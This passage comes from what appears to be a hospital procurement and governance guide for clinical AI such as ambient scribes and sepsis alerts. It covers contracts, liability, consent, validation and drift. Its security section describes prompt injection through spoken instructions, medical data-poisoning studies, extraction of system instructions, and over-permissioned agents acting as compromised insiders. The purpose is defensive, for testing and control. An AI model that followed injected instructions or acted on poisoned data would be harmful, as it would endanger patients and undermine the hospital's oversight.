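Under clause 4, the hospital owns its data, the scribe's drafts, the doctors' corrections and any custom model that the vendor trains on them. Clause 6 forbids the vendor to use this data to train, fine-tune, validate or improve any AI model without written consent. The consent must specify the data, the purpose, the method of de-identification and the period. The sample BAA has a similar ban for PHI.

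Clause 16 requires the vendor to monitor the model continuously and tell the hospital if performance drops. The vendor can hardly do this without checking drafts against the hospital's own recordings, which the word "validate" in clause 6 appears to forbid. The hospital could give standing consent for checks on its own service and keep the rest of the ban.

De-identified data is another weak point, because the BAA's training ban covers only PHI. The sample wording also lets the vendor use PHI only for the contracted services, which should stop it from de-identifying records for its own purposes. But the council suggests adding its provisions to the organisation's standard BAA, which may already permit de-identification. The hospital should look for that permission and delete or narrow it. HIPAA's simpler method of de-identification requires removing 18 kinds of identifier, including voice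 prints, so bleeping out a patient's name may not be enough to de-identify a recording.

Vendors have a reasonable case for learning from customers' data, which the council advises buyers to balance against data protection. If an AI scribe confused two drugs with similar names once in every 20,000 notes, a clinic that writes 10,000 notes a year might never notice the pattern, but a vendor with 500 such clinics could find about 250 cases a year and correct the model. Patients whose speech was rare in the original training data may gain the most. A hospital that refuses to share any data still benefits from improvements that depend on data from other hospitals' patients.

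A ban with specific exceptions is still the better default, because the hospital can agree to share more later but can't easily get its data out of a trained model. The hospital might start by sharing doctors' corrections, with a few words of context, but not the recordings. It would then have to amend another sentence in clause 6, because the vendor promises there, with no exception for consent, not to mix the hospital's data with other customers' or use it to improve its general AI.

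Even with the hospital's consent, HIPAA lets a vendor use PHI only in ways that the hospital itself could, with few exceptions. If the vendor wants identifiable records to develop its next product, it may need authorisation from each patient.

### Approving updates

The council's description of clause 3 calls for the hospital's approval before any update that changes the model architecture, default security settings, data processing or connections to other systems. The sample wording is weaker, giving the hospital the right to delay or reject updates that "do not meet validation criteria", so a hospital that never wrote any criteria may have no grounds to object.

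Clause 11 is much stricter for tools that process PHI. If the scribe vendor switches to another model developer, the vendor needs a contract amendment, an updated privacy assessment and the approval of the hospital's governing body. A vendor with 500 customers would need 2,000 amendments a year if it made four such changes. It would probably refuse the clause, or sign it and ignore it. The hospital could instead require the vendor to get its written approval for a new model or supplier, and keep formal amendments for new uses of patient data.

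### Suppliers, audits and secrecy

Phase 2 includes a right to approve or reject particular subcontractors, but none of the 17 commercial clauses is mainly about subcontractors. The BAA provisions partly address this by requiring the vendor to place the same restrictions on every supplier that handles PHI, and to have a BAA with each AI supplier before any PHI reaches that supplier. The council mentions the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the model developers OpenAI and Anthropic.

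The hospital should still read the suppliers' terms. The scribe vendor may promise that nobody will train on transcripts, while its agreement with the model developer allows training unless the vendor changes a setting. If the vendor forgets to change it, the developer may train on the transcripts despite the promise. The hospital could then make a claim against the vendor, but it has no contract with the developer.

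Clause 12 lets the hospital inspect the vendor's premises, systems and data handling after 30 days' notice, and gives the vendor 30 days to correct any faults. The BAA provisions add a right to check that the vendor obeys the training ban. Inspecting the offices would reveal little about training, so the hospital would need records of the data used to train each version of the model. It also needs a faster procedure after a breach, because important logs could disappear during the 30-day notice period.

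Two other clauses could make faults harder to find. Clause 2 forbids the hospital to try to extract the AI model. A security tester may need to do this, so the hospital should add an exception for authorised tests. Clause 5 makes the vendor's security assessments and performance benchmarks confidential, and a vendor could argue that this includes the hospital's own test results. A hospital that found the scribe unreliable in its emergency department might then be unable to tell another hospital. In Phase 1, the council advises buyers to ask a vendor's existing customers about its product, but customers who signed this clause may not be free to answer.

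### Notice deadlines

The council suggests different deadlines in different places, mostly as examples to adapt. The table sets them beside HIPAA's own limit.

| Event | Deadline | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Planned update | 30 days' notice | Phase 2 and clause 3 |
| Security patch | 72 hours' notice | Phase 2 |
| Emergency security patch | Release within 72 hours | Description of clause 3 |
| Any update, including a security update | Release notes 30 days ahead | Sample wording of clause 3 |
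| Security incident | 24 to 48 hours | Phase 2 |
| Security incident, model failure or performance anomaly | 2 hours if Critical, otherwise 24 hours | Clause 14 |
| Performance drop beyond the agreed limit | 48 hours | Clause 16 |
| Injury, death or near miss | Immediately | Clause 10 |
| Breach of PHI or other security incident involving the AI | 2 days from discovery | BAA provision 5 |
| Breach of unsecured PHI | Without unreasonable delay, and at most 60 days from discovery | HIPAA |

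Under HIPAA, news of a breach can take a long time to pass through a chain of suppliers. A model developer that handles PHI may take up to 60 days to tell the scribe vendor about a theft, and the vendor's own 60 days normally start only then. The hospital might therefore not hear about the theft until 120 days after the developer discovered it, even if neither company delayed unreasonably. The hospital then has up to 60 days to tell its patients. With a two-day limit in both contracts, the hospital would hear within four days.

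The council's deadlines conflict. If thieves copy the scribe's transcripts, clause 14 gives the vendor two hours to report a Critical incident, but the BAA gives it two days. Many BAAs override the commercial contract where the two disagree, so the vendor could claim the longer period. If an update makes the scribe omit allergies, clause 14 allows at most 24 hours and clause 16 allows 48. The contract should state that the shortest deadline applies.

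It should also define a Critical incident, because the sample wording doesn't, and a vendor that rates its own incident one level lower gets an extra 22 hours. The term is also easy to confuse with the Critical impact tier, but even a Medium tool such as the scribe can have a very serious data breach.

The guide gives three conflicting rules for the timing of security patches. Phase 2 has the vendor announce a patch 72 hours in advance, while the description of clause 3 has the vendor release one within 72 hours. The sample wording requires 30 days' notice, with no exception for emergencies. If criminals were already using a flaw in the scribe, that notice period would leave the hospital exposed for a month, and even 72 hours' notice would be too long. The hospital could let the vendor install emergency patches at once, provided that the vendor reports them immediately and can reverse them.

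### What 99.9% uptime means

In clause 9, the vendor guarantees that the system will be available 99.9% of the time, measured monthly. This allows 43.2 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. The hospital receives a 5% credit for each 0.1 percentage point that availability falls below the target.

| Uptime | Downtime in a 30-day month | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 43.2 minutes | None |
| 99.8% | 86.4 minutes | 5% |
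| 99.5% | 216 minutes | 20% |
| 99.0% | 432 minutes | 45% |
| 97.9% | About 15 hours | 100% |

The sample wording doesn't specify what the credit percentage applies to. If it applies to the monthly fee, the example hospital, which pays $240,000 a year for its licences, would get $4,000 back for a month at 99.5% uptime. That may not cover the cost of 100 doctors typing their own notes for an afternoon. Once the credit reaches 100%, the vendor owes nothing more under this clause for further downtime, so the hospital also needs a right to end the contract after repeated or very long outages.

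The guarantee excludes scheduled maintenance, so unless the contract limits when maintenance can happen and how long it can last, the vendor could take the scribe offline every Monday morning and still report perfect uptime. It could also report perfect uptime while the scribe produced dangerous drafts. Clause 9 includes a minimum accuracy but leaves the figure blank, and the sample credits apply only to uptime.

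The vendor may struggle to keep the promise because it depends on other companies. If its own software, the cloud host and the model developer are each available 99.9% of the time, and they fail independently, the scribe is available about 99.7% of the time. That is roughly 130 minutes of downtime a month, three times what the clause allows. The vendor will want to exclude its suppliers' failures from the calculation. The hospital should refuse, because the vendor chose those suppliers and can arrange a backup.

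### Who pays when a patient is harmed

In describing clause 10, the council warns against inappropriately capping damages for AI-related patient harm, but the sample wording does roughly that. It caps the vendor's total liability and does not include patient harm among the exceptions, which are breaches of confidentiality or data security, infringement of intellectual property, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and violations of privacy law.

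The omission could cost a hospital millions of dollars. For example, the scribe might turn "fifteen milligrams" into "fifty", injure a patient, and lead the hospital to settle for $3 million. If the vendor was careless but not grossly negligent, and the cap is one year's fees, the vendor pays at most $240,000 and the hospital or its insurer pays the rest, at least $2.76 million. If the vendor's poor security had instead exposed the same patient's transcript, there would be no cap. The hospital should add an exception for injury or death that the product causes.

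Clause 13 covers indemnity, a promise by one party to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other. The vendor indemnifies the hospital for claims about the AI's output, but only if the hospital used the product properly. The cap in clause 10 probably also limits this promise. In return, the hospital indemnifies the vendor for claims arising from misuse "contrary to documentation and training".

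This exchange is riskier for the hospital than it looks, because the vendor writes the documentation. If the manual tells doctors to check every line of a draft before signing, the vendor can describe any error a doctor missed as misuse. The hospital would then lose its indemnity and might have to pay the vendor's costs. The contract could define misuse more narrowly, for example as using the scribe for a purpose the contract prohibits, and state that overlooking an error in a draft does not count.

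A similar division of responsibility protected the developer of a tool that screens for heart abnormalities in an Alabama wrongful death case. According to *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), the developer avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. But Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding AI companies responsible for what their systems do. Outcomes vary with the facts and the state's law, but the Alabama case is a good reason to read a vendor's disclaimers closely.

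In November 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. If an organisation, such as a hospital, insurer or technology vendor, requires the use of a particular product and that product causes harm, the AMA would hold the organisation responsible.

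The policy followed an AMA paper from late October. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the paper was partly aimed at vendors' indemnification clauses. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA mainly argues that doctors have little control over how AI is developed and deployed, so nobody should expect them to keep it from harming patients.

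The argument is stronger for triage systems than for scribes. A triage system may misjudge how sick a patient is without the doctor's knowledge, or recommend a treatment based on incomplete laboratory results that the doctor can't see. A doctor who uses a scribe has just heard the patient and can correct the dose. Protecting doctors completely would weaken one reason to read the scribe's draft carefully. The AMA's condition that the doctor use the tool as intended might preserve that reason, but it raises the same problem as clause 13, because the vendor defines the intended use.

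The AMA's policy would make indemnity more important to a hospital, because a hospital that orders all its doctors to use the scribe would take on responsibility it might otherwise share with them. The proposal on insurance would help, because an indemnity from a start-up with eight months of cash is worth little after a large claim. The council asks buyers to check a vendor's insurance in Phase 1, but none of its 17 clauses requires the vendor to keep it. A hospital can add that requirement to its contract without waiting for a law.

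### What vendors are likely to accept

The KevinMD opinion piece *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026) criticises vendors whose terms leave clinicians with all the risk of the model's mistakes. It argues that blanket disclaimers were tolerable for scheduling software but are unsuitable for software that writes a suicide risk assessment. It predicts that the companies that succeed in clinical markets will offer clear performance claims and real indemnification.

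Some vendors have been more willing to accept responsibility. Digital Diagnostics makes LumineticsCore, which tests for diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. The company's founder, Michael Abramoff, welcomed an earlier AMA recommendation that developers of autonomous AI accept liability for their systems. Such a company can't easily blame a doctor who never reviewed the result. Hospitals shouldn't expect the same offer from a scribe vendor, which can always blame the doctor who signed the note.

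A ban on training may be easier to obtain, at least from large model developers. In March 2023, OpenAI changed its terms to allow training on data sent through its programming interface only if the customer opted in. A scribe vendor may resist more, because doctors' corrections are some of its best material for improving its product.

Vendors will probably object to several of the council's terms for practical reasons. The compromises below would protect most of what the hospital needs.

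| The hospital's request | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| A right to reject updates | The vendor runs one version for all its customers | A right to switch off the changed feature, or leave without a penalty |
| A right to reject subcontractors | One customer can't choose suppliers for the rest | 30 days' notice of a new supplier, and a right to leave before it receives data |
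| Inspection on demand | Hundreds of customers could demand visits | A yearly independent audit report, and an inspection after a serious breach |
| No cap on liability for patient harm | The vendor can't insure an unlimited risk | A separate, much higher cap, backed by insurance |

A right to end the contract is useful to a hospital only if it has an alternative. The right should also favor the hospital over the vendor. Under the suggested clause 8, either party may end the contract with 90 days' notice, so a vendor could withdraw long before the end of the 12 to 18 months that the council recommends for retiring a product.

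Bargaining power differs greatly between hospitals. A group that buys 5,000 licences can send the vendor its own contract, while a 25-bed hospital may just be asked to click "I agree" on a web page. A resolution published by the AMA quotes a call for consistent privacy and security standards for outside vendors. Common standards would help small hospitals most, because these hospitals would no longer have to negotiate each protection themselves.

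Until then, a small hospital has to choose which terms to push for. The BAA is essential. After that, the hospital should probably put the training ban, quick notice of breaches and the exception for patient harm ahead of uptime credits and inspection rights it is unlikely to use. It could also buy through a purchasing group, which can offer the vendor dozens of customers in return for better terms.

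## Testing a tool before it is used on patients

By the time a hospital reaches Phase 3, it has signed a contract and probably announced a launch date, so there is pressure to avoid a delay. The Health Sector Coordinating Council considers the move into live use one of the riskiest periods in a tool's life. It lists dozens of checks to complete first but rarely specifies which results should stop a release. A hospital should decide that before testing starts, because afterward people may try to explain away a disappointing result. The table lists suggested stopping rules for the ambient scribe.

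| Step | What the hospital does | What should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Lists the ways someone could attack or misuse the scribe | A serious threat has no control, and no named manager has accepted the risk |
| Test environment | Connects the scribe to a copy of the records system that holds invented patients | A draft lands in the wrong chart, or IT can't return to the earlier set-up |
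| Security tests | Tries spoken instructions and checks permissions and logs | A spoken instruction changes a dose or reaches another patient's record |
| Clinical validation | Compares drafts with recordings of the hospital's own consultations | Serious errors exceed a limit set in advance, overall or for one group of patients |
| Privacy assessment | Traces every copy of a recording and settles how to ask for consent | Nobody can say where a copy goes, or doctors have no way to record a refusal |
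| Trial with a few users | Gives the scribe to ten doctors for four weeks | Doctors sign drafts that contain obvious errors |
| Wider release | Adds one department at a time | A new department's error rate exceeds the limit |

The council puts privacy and consent after clinical validation, but for an AI scribe they should come first. The hospital can't compare the scribe's drafts with real consultations until it has recorded some, and it needs consent to do that. A sepsis alert can be tested on old records, so the council's order causes less trouble there.

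### Threat modelling in four settings

Ordinary security tools search a program's code for known mistakes. The council warns that weaknesses in AI are "often behavioral, not syntactic". The same code can handle one sentence safely and the next one badly, so testers have to think of harmful inputs and try them. The council describes four settings:

- In the records system, a model that answers questions about charts could reveal too much. A clerk who may see only appointments might ask it to summarise a colleague's psychiatric history. The model should never have more access than the person asking.
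- In decision support, corrupted training data or false inputs could distort advice. Someone who altered the laboratory values sent to a sepsis alert could silence it, so the hospital should compare those values with the laboratory's own system.
- A patient chatbot takes messages from anyone. A man might pose as his former wife to learn when she has an appointment. The hospital's normal login should establish who he is, because a persuasive story might convince the model.
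- For an ambient scribe, deleting recordings quickly limits leaks, and allowing it only to write drafts limits the harm a spoken command can do.

For each threat, the hospital records how likely it is, how much harm it could do and which control reduces it. Some threats will remain, and the council wants criteria for accepting them. It also wants the criteria for going live to include the threat model's findings, so that they can stop a launch.

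### The OWASP list

For language models, the council adds a checklist of ten risks from the security foundation OWASP. It prints version 2.0 in the guide and tells readers to check for a newer one. OWASP (2026) published a newer version, the 2026 edition, on 3 August. The table follows the new order, as listed in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, and the examples are hypothetical.

| 2026 rank | Risk | Rank in the guide | What it could mean for a scribe |
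|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | A visitor's spoken instruction changes the draft |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | One patient's details appear in another's note |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The scribe can send orders although it only needs to write drafts |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | An update contains a model that someone has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone corrupts the text on which the vendor trains |
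| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A flood of requests slows the scribe or runs up the bill |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The draft describes an examination that never took place |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as "system prompt leakage" | A user gets the scribe to reveal the vendor's instructions |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | A search for a patient's earlier notes returns someone else's |
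| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The records system accepts a draft without checking it |

Embeddings, the ninth risk, are lists of numbers that let software search for text by its meaning.

Nine of the ten names are the same in both editions, so a hospital that used the guide's list doesn't have to start again. The biggest change near the top is the rise of excessive agency, which means giving an AI more power to act than it needs. OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents. In OWASP's September 2026 announcement, Michael Bargury of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, said the experts' ranking matched the incidents most clearly on this risk.

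The ranking covers all industries, so a hospital may order the risks differently. Improper output handling is last on the new list, but it deserves early attention in a tool that writes to medical records. Some of the suggested controls can't be applied by a buyer. For example, the council recommends federated learning, which trains a model at several sites without pooling their data. A hospital can ask whether the vendor does this but can't add it to a finished product.

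### Prompt injection

A language model receives its developer's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts an instruction into the material. With an AI scribe, the instruction could be a sentence someone says in the room or a line in a letter the doctor scans. A patient who wants opioids might say aloud that the note should list an earlier prescription.

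Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, simulated 216 conversations between patients and three small commercial models, using twelve clinical scenarios. They inserted manipulative text into 108 of the conversations. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of those 108 (94%) and maintained it in later answers in 75 (69%). In a much smaller test, leading models of the time also mostly failed.

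A hospital can use the study to decide what to try on its own product, but these percentages don't estimate the risk for a scribe bought today. The models tested are more than a year old, and the researchers could insert text directly into the conversation, which is easier than getting a scribe to follow instructions spoken across the room.

If testers try 50 varied attacks on the model and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 6%, and a real attacker can keep trying. The hospital therefore also needs to limit what the model can do when an attack succeeds. The council recommends keeping the system's instructions separate from users' input, filtering input and output, and treating the output as untrusted. The records system could, for instance, compare every drug and allergy in a draft with the patient's chart and highlight the differences for the doctor.

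### Data poisoning

Data poisoning happens earlier, when someone plants false or harmful material in the data a developer uses to train a model. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (word fragments), or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 fake articles, which cost $5 to generate. Harmful output rose by 4.8%, yet poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests.

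The researchers also built a defence that checks a model's statements against a database of known medical relationships. It caught about 92% of the harmful content.

The experiment used small research models. Commercial developers filter their data and train their models further, which might remove some of the effect. But a hospital can't inspect that work, and the result is a good reason not to rely on a vendor's benchmark scores alone.

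The example hospital's own corrections may be a more immediate danger. If the vendor trains the scribe on them, someone using a doctor's stolen account could train it to make errors, such as leaving out a particular warning. The hospital should ask who can add training data and how the vendor checks it. It should also keep a set of test consultations that the vendor has never seen, to reuse after updates.

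### AI agents as insiders

The council compares an AI agent with access to records and too many permissions to a "compromised insider". The agent logs in with valid credentials, so a firewall won't stop it, and its actions look like ordinary work. Anyone who manipulates it with a prompt injection can use its access without stealing a password. Unlike an employee, though, an agent can't be deterred by the threat of dismissal, and a flaw in one copy is probably present in all of them.

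Suppose the scribe's vendor adds an agent that reads charts before the day's appointments and proposes overdue tests. The council's advice leads to four rules:

- The agent has its own account. If it borrowed the doctor's, the log couldn't show which of them opened a chart.
- IT protects the agent's credentials as carefully as those of its most powerful software accounts, and can cancel them at once.
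- The agent can open only the charts it needs and can propose orders but not send them.
- IT records the agent's normal behaviour and watches for departures from it, such as a burst of activity at midnight.

An AI agent's permissions matter most. If a hospital holds 200,000 charts but the agent can open only those of the day's 60 patients, an attacker who takes over the agent can reach only 60 charts that day. If the agent could open every chart, monitoring might not detect the attack until the attacker had copied thousands.

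In its checklist for language models, the council also wants AI to recommend medication changes but never carry them out. This rule makes more sense for language models than for a device built to do one narrow task. If it applied to all AI, it would forbid the AI-controlled insulin pump, which the council gives as an example of a Critical tool.

The AMA published its own framework for agents in October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* that the framework's basic principle is that an agent performing clinical functions must be supported by evidence and keep performing well. The framework's four questions cover which tasks an agent may do, in which situations, and who is accountable for its actions.

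The two documents address different failures. An agent can recommend the wrong test even if it has narrow permissions and its own account, and excellent clinical results don't prevent too many people from knowing its password. A hospital could combine the two by expanding the agent's authority in stages. At first, it would hide the agent's proposals from doctors and compare them with what the doctors ordered. If they matched well, doctors would start to see the proposals and approve or reject them. The hospital would wait for months of good results before it considered letting the agent send even routine orders itself. If it did allow this, it would have to treat the agent as a Critical tool.

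### Why local results can differ

The council wants hospitals to test a model on data from their own patients and compare the results with the vendor's. One reason is that the same alert can be useful in one hospital and a nuisance in another, even if the vendor's figures are correct.

Suppose a sepsis alert flags 80% of patients who have sepsis (80% sensitivity) and doesn't go off for 90% of those who don't (90% specificity). The table shows the results for 1,000 patients in two hospitals.

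| | 10% have sepsis | 2% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 4 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |

Nurses in the second hospital answer about six false alarms for every real one, and they may start to ignore the alert. The hospital could raise the threshold for an alarm, but the alert would then miss more cases.

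Sensitivity and specificity can also change between hospitals, for instance because one laboratory reports results more slowly. Measuring these changes requires data from many patients. At the second hospital, 1,000 past admissions include only 20 sepsis cases. If the alert catches 16 of them, its true sensitivity could be from about 58% to 92%. With 5,000 admissions and 80 of 100 cases caught, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%. A small hospital might need to use several years of records or combine its records with those of neighbouring hospitals.

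Old records may not show how the alert behaves with live data, so the hospital should next run it for a few weeks without showing the alarms to nurses. The hospital should stop the release if the alert misses too many cases or produces more alarms than the nurses can answer.

### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model from Epic, the records company, shows how poorly a tool can perform at a particular site. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital group. Patients developed sepsis in 7% of the stays. At the threshold tested, the model raised alarms in 18% of all stays but caught only a third of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the stays with alarms involved sepsis.

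The researchers also compared pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without. The model gave the patient with sepsis the higher score 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Epic's own figures were 76% to 83%.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, which the company expects customers to do before live use. If Epic is right, that is another reason for local validation, because a hospital can't know how to tune a model it hasn't tested. In 2022, Casey Ross reported in STAT that Epic had overhauled the model and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients' data before using it.

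A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), repeated the comparison of pairs for the original version. The model was right 87% of the time using scores from the whole hospital stay, but 62% using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It did little better than chance using only scores from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a common test for infection, so its scores seemed to reflect what doctors already suspected.

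An alert is of little use if it repeats what the doctor already thinks, so a hospital should score it only on data from before the staff acted. It is still unclear from these studies how well the newer version works. The example hospital, whose sepsis model has run for three years without review, should find out which version it has and test that version.

### Telling patients and asking for consent

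The council advises hospitals to assess privacy risks, update their privacy notices if necessary and obtain consent "where required". It suggests basing disclosure on the organisation's policy and risk tolerance, with more openness about high-risk AI. That approach is a poor starting point for a scribe, which scores only Medium but makes recordings that state law may restrict. HIPAA generally allows a hospital to share information with a vendor for treatment without asking the patient, but a stricter state law on recording still applies.

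California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded. In late November 2025, a patient sued Sharp HealthCare in San Diego over an AI scribe made by Abridge, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He learned of the recording when he read the notes from his July appointment. He alleges that the software automatically wrote in patients' charts that they had consented when they had not, KPBS (2025) reports. The suit cites damages of $5,000 per violation, according to a news story carried by ArcaMax. At that rate, a clinic that recorded 10,000 visits without consent could in theory owe $50 million.

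More suits over Abridge's scribe followed. Patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare in federal court in California on 8 April 2026, according to TechTarget's *Sutter Health, MemorialCare face class action lawsuit over AI scribe use*. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) describes a suit under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law that involves Allegheny Health Network. In Ohio, a parent sued Dayton Children's Hospital, alleging that Abridge used children's conversations to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes this, according to Van Alstin's *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. Van Alstin reports that the case has class-action status, but courts rarely grant this so early, so the parent may only have asked for it.

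None of these four cases appears to have produced a ruling on whether the hospital broke the law, but cases about other AI recording tools offer some hints. In February 2025, a federal court in California let a suit against Google go ahead, reasoning that the maker of an AI voice product can count as an outside eavesdropper if it has the "capability" to use the data for its own benefit (Goodwin, 2025). By that reasoning, a contract that bans training on recordings may not protect a hospital if the vendor could still use them. But this early ruling decided only that the case could continue. Holland & Knight (2026) found in May that courts had ruled both for and against companies and had set no clear rule. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) reports that plaintiffs were still bringing new claims in October.

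A judge in Washington state ruled that patients have no right to the audio recorded by an AI scribe, comparing it to a doctor's handwritten notes, according to the AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. The ruling spares hospitals some work but makes it harder for patients to check a disputed note.

A hospital that operates in several states would find it simplest to ask every patient for consent. Before the recording starts, the doctor should explain that an outside company will process it and ask whether the patient agrees to be recorded and whether the company may use the recording to improve its products. Relatives and interpreters in the room need to agree too. The doctor should then enter the answer by hand. If the scribe adds a sentence about consent to every note, the hospital should turn that feature off before using the scribe with patients, because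 the sentence isn't evidence that the patient agreed and may be false.

### From ten doctors to the whole hospital

The council suggests starting with a few users or a single department, with closer monitoring than usual. In the example hospital, ten doctors who each write 20 notes a day would produce 4,000 notes in four weeks, enough to reveal many problems that did not appear in the test environment. The doctors should not all be volunteers, since enthusiasts may forgive faults that would annoy their colleagues. Trial users need training before they start, as does everyone who joins later.

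The council also wants hospitals to test for overreliance by checking that the workflow forces a person to verify critical decisions. But a doctor can click "approve" without checking the draft. A better test is to give the trial doctors 50 drafts about invented patients, each with a serious error, mixed in with correct ones, and count the errors they miss. Suppose they miss 20. If 3% of the scribe's real drafts contain a serious error, about 1.2% of signed notes would still have one, or 24 notes a day with all 100 doctors using the scribe.

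The hospital should not expand the trial with results like these, even though a doctor reviewed every note. It could ask the vendor to highlight doses and allergies in each draft, then repeat the test with new errors.

Each new department needs its own sample of notes. The vendor has not tested the scribe with small children, so the children's clinic should keep typing its notes until the hospital has done so.

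## Monitoring performance and checking updates

An AI tool that passed every test before launch can still get worse, because the hospital's patients, its other systems or the model itself may change. Phase 4 of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's process covers the period from launch to retirement. The hospital tracks the tool's performance, checks it after every update, and reassesses the tool and its vendor, typically once a year or when the contract is up for renewal.

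The council makes the tool's business owner accountable for monitoring performance, drift and bias, and its sample contract also requires the vendor to monitor drift. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) recommends a similar division, in which the developer tracks drift and stability and the health care organisation checks that the tool is safe in its own workflow. Waiting for complaints is unlikely to be enough, according to the same paper. Few vendors seem to have planned to do more than that, since only 9% of FDA-registered AI tools came with a plan for monitoring after release, according to a finding cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025).

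### What to measure

The council lists measures but does not choose which to use for particular tools. The table shows how the main ones apply to the ambient scribe and the sepsis alert.

| Measure | Scribe | Sepsis alert | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | Drafts with a wrong or missing fact | Missed cases and false alarms | Reviewers overlook omissions, and diagnoses arrive late |
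| Overrides | How much doctors change the drafts | How often nurses dismiss alarms | Fewer changes can mean better output or careless review |
| Results by patient group | Errors by language, accent and age | Missed cases by age, sex and race | Small groups supply few cases |
| Input data | Recordings that are cut off or unclear | Test results that are missing or late | Complete data can still be wrong |
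| Use | Share of visits with a draft | Alarms per day | Staff may drop an accurate tool because it is slow |

Overrides are easy to count but hard to interpret. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month AI scribe pilot with 31 physicians at UC Davis Health. The physicians left 15% of drafts unchanged. One physician changed 2% of the words on average and another changed 69%, so a hospital's average could change just because a physician who edits heavily was away.

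Doctors may also edit less because the drafts have improved. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI scribe drafts and doctors' edits at the University of California, San Francisco, for 60 days before and after a known model update. The new drafts were shorter and better organised, so doctors spent less effort restructuring them and cutting needless text. An alarm based on edits would have gone off because the product had improved. A hospital therefore needs to check some notes by hand to find out why editing has changed.

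### Drift in the data and drift in the right answer

New scanners at the Mayo Clinic caused a clear case of data drift, a change in the incoming data. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the clinic monitors 17 radiology tools it built. One tool outlines arteries in the head and neck. Its developers had trained it only on images from older CT scanners, and it often failed on the new scanners' larger images and thinner slices, although the patients' arteries were no different. Specialists took a median of 44 minutes to prepare a case without the tool's outline, compared with 19 minutes with it.

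Concept drift occurs when the right answer for the same data changes. Suppose a hospital starts sending nurses to visit heart failure patients after they go home. Fewer of these patients are readmitted, although their ages, test results and histories look the same as before. A model trained on earlier patients now overestimates their risk of readmission.

A hospital can often spot data drift within days by comparing new inputs with those from the original tests. To find concept drift, it usually has to wait for outcomes, which takes at least 30 days for a model that predicts 30-day readmission.

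Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems in live use at one large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models during that time. One of them, a sepsis model, made about 410,000 predictions for 26,000 patients.

| Period | Pairs of patients ranked correctly | Calibration slope | Calibration intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | 80% | 0.99 | 0.01 |
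| First six months | 79% | 0.86 | −0.21 |
| After six months | 75% | 0.69 | −0.41 |

Each pair consists of one patient with sepsis and one without, as in the Michigan studies of Epic's model. Calibration measures whether predicted risks match what happens, and a perfectly calibrated model has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. If the last row describes a single fitted line, only about 63% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% developed sepsis. The predicted risks were already inaccurate in the first six months, when the model still ranked patients about as well as before, so a hospital that tracked only the ranking would have noticed the problem late.

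Missing and late input data, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran, were much more closely linked to the decline than changes in the patients' demographics. These data problems were also visible immediately, while confirmed sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days. Nurses' responses to the alerts were not clearly linked to the decline. These are correlations from four systems at one organisation, so they don't prove that fixing the missing data would have fixed the models. But counting missing inputs takes little effort, and a hospital would want to repair a broken data feed anyway.

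A much larger American study, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, also found drift without much change in the patients. It covered 7.2 million veterans in the Veterans Health Administration between 2016 and 2021. Their average age and number of illnesses barely changed. Even so, false positives increased and a smaller share of the model's flags were correct, as *From model failure to system harm* reports.

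### How many cases to check

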